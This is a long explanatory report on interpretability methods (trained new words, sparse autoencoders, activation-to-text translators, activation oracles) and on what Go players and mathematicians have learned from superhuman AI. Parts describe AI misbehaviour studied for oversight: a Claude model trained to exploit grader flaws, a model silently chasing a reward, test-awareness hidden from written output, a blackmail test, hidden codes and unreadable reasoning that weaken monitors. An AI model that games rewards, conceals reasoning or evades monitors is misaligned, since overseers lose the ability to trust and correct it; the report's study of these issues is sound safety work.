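The position paper also argues that putting concepts into words makes researchers choose a useful level of detail. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, because nobody would need it twice, while "thing" is too vague to convey much. Chess players have words such as "fork", for one piece attacking two others at once, because they kept needing to talk about that situation. For a neural network, a full record of its calculations is too detailed to be useful, and a record of its inputs and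 outputs is too coarse.

Hewitt and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that researchers need better ways to produce explanations in ordinary language. People often learn something new without coining a word for it, by combining words they already have into a longer description. On this view, nobody can understand a concept that nobody can describe in ordinary language. Hewitt and colleagues reply that such descriptions would often be too long to use repeatedly or to combine with other ideas.

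This reply is strongest when concepts build on one another. Suppose a definition has 20 words, and three of them are unfamiliar terms with 20-word definitions of their own. Writing everything out in ordinary words takes 17 + 3 × 20, or 77 words. If each of those three definitions also contains three unfamiliar terms, the total is 17 + 3 × 77, or 248, and one more layer brings it to 761. A 761-word phrase is too long to reason with, but someone who had learned the terms would need only the original 20 words.

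That person would still have had to learn all the terms first, or 39 definitions if none of them repeat. A new word saves effort each time people use it, but only after they have learned what it means. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and write that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. In the experiments on people, too, naming a category helped learners only a little, and not always. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since overseers need the long description while they are learning a concept and the short word once they know it.

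### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the proposal on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary and started it with the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate" or "single". They then trained only the new word's embedding.

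The training data for each concept came from 700 questions, with three sample answers to each. Each example consisted of a question, the request "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and an answer that showed the concept. For one word, every answer was a single sentence long. Training adjusted the embedding to make the model more likely to produce such answers and less likely to produce its usual ones. Because nothing else in the model changed, anything it learned about the concept had to be in the new embedding.

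The researchers measured success as a share of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples:

*share = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)*

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, which works out to answers of about two sentences.

Next, the researchers asked the model what the word meant, and they call its answer a *self-verbalization*. After training on examples of deliberately wrong answers, without any description of them, the model wrote that such answers had "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and were "like a digital shrug".

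A fluent description may still be false, so the researchers used a check called *plug-in evaluation*. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They tested single-word synonyms that the model had suggested and long descriptions. To get a long description, they asked the model twelve questions and had a more powerful model summarise its answers.

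| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

(A share above 100 per cent means that the model went further than the examples.)

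The long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained word on average, which is impressive given that the model was putting a list of numbers into words. But its replies may have demonstrated the concept as well as described it. The replies about the word for frequent use of "like" seem to have contained many uses of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the summarising model used this as a clue. A summariser that reads twelve very short replies could similarly infer from their length alone that the word means "short".

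Many of the synonyms also seem to come from the embedding each word started with. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". An overseer who relied on these lists would learn what the words had meant before training.

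### A synonym that only machines understand

In an early, informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. The researchers first took this for a failure, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 per cent of the gap to a single sentence. Asked for a lack answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat." The word also cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4.

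Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they reliably change a model's behaviour in ways people wouldn't expect from their meaning. Another example is "unrivaled", which made answers more flattering and closed 25 per cent of the gap. Part of the effect of "lack" may come from the oddness of the request, since asking for "a text answer" also closed 60 per cent of the single-sentence gap. Comparing "lack" with random nouns would show how unusual its effect is.

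As "lack" shows, plug-in evaluation can't test whether people would understand a description, because a description passes if it has the right effect on a model. The long descriptions in the table are mostly plain English, so a reader can probably use them, but the percentages don't measure this. To test it, researchers would have to give people the descriptions and ask them to pick out new examples.

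People might also be able to learn what "lack" means to the models, since someone who read twenty lack answers could probably soon write one. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the same experiments, asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the terse tone of the new word, but using "lack" does. The training examples had apparently taught the model a slightly different concept from the one the researchers intended, and "lack" was closer to what the model had learned.

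### Who chose the concepts

Nearly all the concepts in these experiments came from people. The researchers chose concepts, such as flattery or refusals, and asked a strong language model to write examples. They also used five concepts from a public collection, including words related to islands and to payments. The experiments therefore show that a model can often describe a concept that people have put into it. Such a description is easier to check than a description of the model's own concept, because the researchers already know the right one.

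One concept comes closer to the case that matters for overseers, because people can state its rule without knowing what the answers that satisfy it are like. The researchers trained a word, "likely", on answers that a Gemini model rated as more probable than a reference answer. The average difference had to be at least 0.03 per byte (roughly one letter) on a logarithmic scale. For two 500-letter answers, a difference of 0.03 per byte makes one about three million times as probable as the other. With the trained word, Gemma produced answers that met the rule 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it had only five examples in the prompt.

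That result shows that a word can capture a concept people find hard to describe, at least well enough to control a model with it. It doesn't show that the model could explain the concept to anyone. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that it isn't yet clear when self-verbalization works, and suggests it may be less likely to work for tasks that depend less on particular words.

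### Labelling the parts of a network

Teaching a word requires examples of the concept, so it is little use to an overseer who doesn't know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders start from the activations instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each activation list as a sum of just a few of them:

*h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Here *h* is the list of activations, each *d* is a pattern from the dictionary, and each *f* is that pattern's strength, which is nearly always zero. For example, if the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0, 1), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the activations (3, 2, 3) are three times the first pattern plus once the second. Researchers call each pattern a feature and hope it corresponds to a single concept.

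The dictionary's features come without labels. The usual way to label one is to collect the texts in which it is most active and ask a person or another language model what those texts have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a post for the interpretability website Neuronpedia, points out that this involves many subjective choices. The label can depend on which texts the labeller sees and how the instructions are worded. If the twenty strongest examples all mention God, the labeller will probably write "God", even if the feature is also weakly active for mountains and cathedrals. This is the same kind of error as translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" when the word also covers hares.

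Labelling is also biased towards human concepts. When the texts that activate a feature have nothing obvious in common, a labeller may call the feature uninterpretable or settle for the nearest familiar idea. Some of these features may be meaningless and others may represent concepts that people lack, but a reader can't tell which from the label.

Some researchers doubt that a separate dictionary is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one older image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to people. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. If Cammarata's working hypothesis is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons directly,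 but they will still have to decide what to call them.

### Translating activations into sentences

A dictionary entry is a single pattern with a short label, but a sentence can combine ideas in ways that nobody listed in advance. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced a method for producing such sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method in plain terms, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

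The method uses three copies of the same language model. The target model processes some text, and the researchers record its activations in one layer at one point in the text. A second copy, the *verbalizer*, receives those activations in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about them. A third, the *reconstructor*, estimates the original activations from these paragraphs alone.

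Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't grade the paragraphs directly. They grade the reconstruction:

*score = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average over many texts. The expression ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between *h* and *ĥ*. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors and rewards the verbalizer for paragraphs that lead to smaller errors.

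At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received activations in this form. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. Scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 with the main training.

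The finished paragraphs use human vocabulary largely because of this first stage. Text can get a good reconstruction score without being readable. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalizers' text became garbled even as their scores improved.

### What the translations have found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. Long before the reply, the paragraphs repeatedly described the user as probably a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found questions that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

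The researchers also tested some descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's paragraphs did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the paragraphs, had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not specify which number to choose, so this is good evidence that the paragraphs had captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

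Anthropic has also used the method to look for signs that a model's activations represent the situation as a test when its written output doesn't mention one. Such signs appeared in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and in 26 per cent of problems from a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing situations but not for measuring what a model believes. The researchers applied the method to 50 randomly chosen points in each transcript and counted the transcript if the paragraph produced for any point mentioned a test. If one paragraph in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be counted for that reason alone. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the method found fewer signs than the model's written remarks contained.

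In the hardest trial, an AI auditor examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. This training led to odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and the auditor had to find the motive behind them. Anthropic reports that, without seeing the training data, auditors succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new method and less than 3 per cent of the time without it. Auditors with the method did not find significantly more of the odd habits. The result also depended on the choice of layer, because verbalizers trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

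In all these cases, the paragraphs revealed a familiar idea that the model had not written down. People already know what it means to take someone for a Russian speaker, to want a reward or to suspect a test. The method has made progress on revealing unspoken thoughts, which is a different problem from conveying unfamiliar concepts. It also works only on systems that can write. AlphaZero has no language, so a copy of it could not serve as a verbalizer.

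### Errors in the translations

The verbalizer's paragraphs often contain false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. They found that statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and that statements that recurred at several points in the text were also more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstruction score improved.

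Readers can catch an invented detail about a text by checking the text, but they have nothing similar to check for a statement about the model's reasoning. The researchers hoped the reconstructor might help, because deleting a true statement should damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. On average it did, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual statements were true.

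The amount of text the verbalizer produces limits how much anyone can check. It writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation list. Translating every point in a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens, which would take a person roughly 250 hours to read without a break. In practice, people either sample a few points or have another language model summarise the paragraphs, and that summary may introduce further errors.

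### From a good reconstruction to a reader's understanding

A text that lets a machine rebuild 75 per cent of an activation does not necessarily let a person understand 75 per cent of it. An invented example shows two reasons why.

Suppose a language model screens loan applications. The topic of an application accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, and the applicant's tone accounts for 15 per cent. A concept that no human has accounts for 5 per cent, and miscellaneous details account for the remaining 20. The unfamiliar concept is present in half of the applications and determines which ones the model recommends. A paragraph that perfectly conveys only the topic and tone will score 0.75, which is good by the standards of the real experiments, but it omits the concept the overseer needed to know about.

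Now suppose the verbalizer happens to write "courteous" when the unfamiliar concept is present and "polite" when it is absent. The reconstructor learns the difference, and the score rises to 0.80. The text now contains all the information about the decision, but a reader will think the text is about manners.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such hidden codes by having a language model paraphrase the paragraphs, shuffle their points or translate them into French. The scores fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. In the loan example, if a paraphraser chose between "courteous" and "polite" at random, the reconstructor would get the concept wrong half the time. Each wrong guess is off by twice the concept's distance from its average, so the squared error is four times the concept's share of the variation. Averaged over right and wrong guesses, the error is twice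 that share, or 10 per cent, so the score would drop noticeably, from 0.80 to 0.70.

But the drop depends on how much of the variation the concept accounts for, and a concept can be important without accounting for much. If its share were half a per cent, the drop would be 0.01, which could easily go unnoticed among the small drops that paraphrasing causes anyway. The test also works only if paraphrasing destroys the code. "Lack" had much the same odd meaning for Gemma and Gemini, so a paraphraser that is itself a language model might preserve a meaning that people would miss. The tests are good evidence against a code that accounts for much of the variation and doesn't survive paraphrasing, but much weaker evidence that people read the paragraphs correctly.

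The part that the reconstructor fails to rebuild is just as hard to interpret. It might be noise, or ordinary information that longer training would recover, since scores kept rising during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it might also include information that can't be put into words, which they call "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a secret trigger built into it may be unable to state the trigger, even though other tools can detect it. The researchers also found that the version with the highest score doesn't always produce the most informative text. Their version for Opus 4.6 had lower reconstruction scores than those for two smaller models, but did best on four of five tests of what the paragraphs revealed.

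### Asking questions about activations

*Activation Oracles* (2025), by Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues, describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle receives the activations and a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer. This suits an overseer who wants to know one thing and doesn't want to read several paragraphs of general description. The oracle's training includes questions whose answers researchers know, such as what instructions the other model had received, and practice at predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

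These oracles can sometimes report information in the activations that is not in the text, including information from altered models unlike those in their training. But they learn from questions with known answers, which is a serious limitation when people lack the concept. Nobody can write the correct answer to a question about such a concept, or would even know to ask the question. An oracle could describe the concept only by generalising from familiar ones.

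In March 2026, Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda reported that activation oracles were hard to use because they often invented details or gave answers too vague to be wrong. They also described a problem they called text inversion, where an oracle may use another model's activations to work out roughly what the original text said, then answer from that text as any reader could. A correct answer produced this way is not evidence of how the other model reasoned.

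Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems. They split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote new training questions about the second part, to be answered using activations from the first. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text alone. With this and other changes, the score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. But they describe the gains in capability as marginal, and say that in many settings a person could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

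They also found that some earlier tests had been too harsh. When they asked an oracle whether a model was flattering the user, it was right only half the time, because it nearly always answered "no". But it gave "yes" a higher probability when that was correct, which showed that it had the information. It scored 0.83 on a measure based on those probabilities, where 0.5 is chance.

Repeating a question can filter out many invented answers. In one test, the oracle had to name a word that another model was hiding, and it was right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked each question ten times and kept only the answers that came up at least eight times. This left answers in 19.4 per cent of cases, and 94.3 per cent of those were right. Out of 1,000 cases, however, an overseer would lose about 280 correct answers that the oracle gave less consistently. Repetition helps with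 random errors, but it would not catch an oracle that misreads a concept in the same way every time.

Questions can also suggest their own answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. An oracle asked whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker can make a plausible guess from the question, so a verbalizer that mentions Russian without being asked provides stronger evidence. Overseers looking for unfamiliar concepts have another reason to prefer descriptions produced without questions, because they wouldn't know what to ask.

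Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, read activations out as single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that is better at finding the intermediate ideas a model uses to reach an answer. The lens can choose only from the model's existing vocabulary, so a concept without a word could appear only as a mixture of words that nearly fit.

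Lin and Chanin combined methods by giving features from a sparse autoencoder to a verbalizer. The verbalizer produced passable labels for some of the features, though Lin and Chanin say they don't know why. Such labels could still be useful leads, but they need the same checking as any others.

### Strange words in written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it without special tools. Overseers can rely on this reasoning only if the words mean what they appear to mean. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero, which had learned to reason mainly by trial and error, often mixed languages in the same passage. When DeepSeek rewarded a model for keeping to one language, the model's performance fell slightly.

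Later that year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI described odder word use in OpenAI's model o3. Its reasoning repeatedly included words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" where they made little sense in ordinary English. Perhaps training had given these words new meanings that helped the model reason, as with "lack". Or they might be filler that training never removed because it did no harm.

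Arun Jose's 2025 study of 14 reasoning models gives some support to both explanations. Most of the models sometimes wrote reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave clear answers. When Jose made a model rely on only the readable parts, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped it reach correct answers. But when models tried the same questions repeatedly, the readability of their reasoning did not correlate with their performance. If the strange words were an efficient private language, one would expect attempts that used more of them to succeed more often.

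An overseer can see a strange word, collect examples of it and test what happens without it, but reasoning that a model never writes down is harder to study. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

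This is one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities over the past year, as it described in December 2026. The team had aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

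The evidence supports that caution even for familiar concepts, where researchers can check a translation against other tools or the training data. A translation of a machine-only concept would be harder to check and more likely to mislead, because the verbalizer learned to write from descriptions in ordinary human terms. It might produce a sensible paragraph about the nearest human idea, and the reader could not tell from the paragraph that the model's concept was different.

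## What Go players and mathematicians have learned from superhuman systems

The chess, retina and cancer studies each gave a few people a short lesson and then a test. In Go, a whole profession has been studying superhuman programs since 2016, and mathematicians began to receive machine-made proofs in large numbers in 2026. Neither field had random assignment or a control group, so the record can show that people's play or work changed after the systems arrived, but not how much of the change came from the machines' ideas rather than from better study tools, extra practice or people copying one another. It also doesn't show directly what anyone understood.

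### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. Players traditionally use the third line from the edge to secure space along the edge, and the fourth to build strength towards the centre. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol was a stone on the fifth line, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Most professionals thought such a move gave away too much space at the edge. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, and later said AlphaGo had shown that moves people thought creative were really conventional.

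Commentators explained afterwards that AlphaGo's move 37 worked well with its other stones across the board, and moves of this kind became more common in professional games. But it is easy to find an explanation for a move after it has succeeded. To show that they understand the idea behind move 37, players would have to distinguish positions where it works from similar ones where it doesn't, and the move's popularity is no evidence that they can.

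Players can more clearly explain another change, in how they play the corners. When an opponent had a stone where two fourth lines cross, later versions of AlphaGo often played underneath it early in the game, where two third lines cross. Textbooks had warned against doing this so soon because it gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. AlphaGo left out an exchange of moves that the textbook sequence included, so the wall kept some weaknesses and AlphaGo was free to play elsewhere sooner. Within a couple of years, professionals were doing this routinely and could explain why it worked in terms they had used all their lives.

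### Seventy-one years of professional games

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 to measure how much the whole profession had changed. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. The less a player's move reduced the chance of winning compared with the program's choice, the better the decision. If the chances were 51 and 54 per cent, for example, the player had given up three percentage points.

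Go players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also found that novel moves, which nobody had played in the same situation in an earlier recorded game, became more common and became associated with better decisions.

The timing is good evidence that the programs contributed to the change, since few other explanations would account for such a shift across the profession in just those years. But the program that judged move quality was of the same general kind as the ones the players were studying, so players who learned to choose the moves it rated highly would score better even in positions where its ratings were wrong. And Shin and colleagues measured novelty by comparing each move with earlier human games, so the first professional to copy a program's usual opening would count as having played something new.

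### Memorised moves and understood principles

Professionals memorise openings, and a player can repeat a memorised move without knowing its purpose. Memory helps most at the start of a game, where the same positions keep coming up. Sukwoong Choi, Hyo Kang and colleagues compared 749,190 professional moves from before and after a strong program became publicly available, and found the largest improvement in the early stages. Memorisation could explain this, but so could genuine learning, because players had been least certain in the opening and had the most to learn there. Players also made fewer and smaller errors, and younger players improved more than older ones.

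Players who had only memorised a program's moves should not get better at finding other moves, so the moves where players differed from the program are more informative. The essayist Henrik Karlsson reported in 2023 that, by the calculations of Shin and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program. The other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were still better than those of earlier professionals.

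This is the best evidence that players learned something general, though it isn't conclusive. Some of those moves may have been ranked second or third by a program, and players can memorise those too. A well-memorised opening might also lead to positions that are easier to play. Even if players did learn new principles, their moves show only that they can use them. Much the same is true of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess puzzles.

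### A person who beat a superhuman Go program

The clearest case of a person learning a machine's idea in Go involves a strategy for beating Go programs. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an AI solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it.

The program had found a weakness in KataGo's play. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it could no longer save it.

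Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy from the attacking program's games. Without computer help, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked program based on KataGo. Some of the same researchers later tried several ways to repair the weakness, but newly trained attacking programs defeated every one.

Pelrine did more than copy a sequence of moves, because KataGo's replies differed from game to game. Unlike AlphaZero's chess concepts, this idea can be explained to a beginner in a few sentences. Rings, surrounding and capture are all familiar, and the only new part is that KataGo misjudges them. People had played against KataGo for years without noticing this fault, but once a machine had found it, someone far weaker than KataGo could recognise, use and explain it. This is encouraging for overseers. However, any Go player can see that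 KataGo's mistake is a mistake, so this case doesn't show that people could as easily learn the concepts behind KataGo's good play.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

A Go player finds out within hours whether an idea won the game, but a mathematician may need months to check whether a proof is correct, and longer to learn anything from it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, describing progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours because of errors. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according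 to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and exposition in future releases.

About 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which people or machines can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. None of the three withdrawn papers did. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains that a successful check is only as good as the statement that goes with it. The post gives a two-line attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that

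*aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ*

for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as written is false. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement, though not any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper offers a proof of a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. Even reading a statement can be a lot of work. A machine-checked proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem.

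An expert committee met the same problem with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use it to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but nobody had shown that the theory makes full mathematical sense in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

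On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still checking that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November, they had finished and reported on this first submission. They could do this in weeks because they already knew what Yang–Mills theory was supposed to be. If the theorem had been about a concept that existed only in the model, they would have had nothing to compare it with.

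### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

The difference shows up even in very simple mathematics. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n²*, so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove this step by step, suppose it holds for some *n*. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and

*n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²*

so it holds for the next case as well. Someone can check every symbol of this and still not see why odd numbers have anything to do with squares. A picture helps. Draw a square of dots and add an L-shaped border along two sides, and the border always contains the next odd number of dots. Someone who has seen this can also guess what happens with a cube that grows by layers, where 1 + 7 + 19 = 27. The person who only checked the algebra has no reason to think of cubes.

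Mathematicians are now in the algebra-checker's position with the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states where a certain function equals zero, and it has many consequences for prime numbers. One is that the number of primes up to *x*, written π(*x*), stays close to a smooth estimate called li(*x*):

*|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π* for every *x* of at least 2,657

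The π on the right is the number 3.14159. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is about 130 too high, and the formula limits the error to less than 550. Since the hypothesis is now proved, anyone can rely on the formula's limit for numbers too large to check, without having read the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. He admitted that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). No paper accompanied it. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then that this was a joke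 and the true figure was 60,000. At ten pages an hour, that is about three years of full-time reading. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since how we define it doesn't make the theorem any less certain. But they are right that most mathematicians wanted the insight more than the certainty. Many had believed the hypothesis for decades and had already worked out its consequences.

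Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison fits the shock, but move 37 was a single stone that everyone could see, and players could start trying similar moves the next day, which nobody could do with the proof's 17 million lines of code.

### The first ten days of reading

The work of making the proof readable began at once. McBurnett lists several versions that appeared by the end of November.

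| Version | Length | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | About 17 million lines | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| Shorter Lean proof with a reading guide | About 300,000 lines | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude |
| Full exposition | 265 pages | Claude, Codex and Gemini, under Michael Rubinstein's direction |
| Readable account | 73 pages | Claude, under Jimmie Adriazola's direction |
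| Outline of the shorter proof | 45 pages | Michael Rubinstein |

The unreadable proof shrank to the length of a long research paper in ten days. This supported Alpöge's guess that most of the original length was unrelated to the depth of the ideas.

AI systems did much of this work, though, and a readable document doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it. Lean checked the code but not the prose that explains it. Adriazola's account lists the steps still taken on trust, so readers at least know where to be careful. The mathematician Terence Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones. A reader could follow every page of such an account and still miss the main idea.

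A better sign of understanding would be someone using the method on a new problem. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended it to related hypotheses for whole families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems hold. But Axiom also builds AI that writes Lean proofs, so this may show only that one AI system can reuse another's method. A mathematician adapting the method without AI help would be better evidence that people understand it.

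A proof can be readable and still be wrong. Alessandro Masullo published a rival 940-page argument for the hypothesis, written without AI, which mathematicians could read. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The argument also depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Alpöge's proof was correct, although mathematicians could hardly read it.

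People can follow a machine's result much more easily when it concerns a calculation they have done themselves. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get nearly 90 per cent right. When the testers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the errors were in the human solutions. This was correct, and the model had in fact solved 49 of the 50. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the flawed answers, now has the model look through a different old paper every day. The physicists could follow these corrections without learning a new concept once the relevant line was pointed out to them.

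### New concepts or new combinations

Everything in a Lean proof is defined in terms of other things, down to a few basic notions that people chose. So no concept in the proof can be untranslatable in Davidson's sense, though its full definition can still be too long for a person to reason with. If Claude relied on a useful new idea, the idea might appear in the code as a definition that the proof uses repeatedly, or it might be unnamed and spread over thousands of similar steps.

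The evidence so far points towards new combinations of known ideas. Douglas and colleagues complain that OpenAI's Yang–Mills construction rests on earlier work without properly crediting it, so at least some of the central ideas came from humans. Missing credit also makes a proof harder to learn from, because readers can't see which parts are new. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics, reports that the 1,147-page proof is widely seen as confirming what physicists already assumed.

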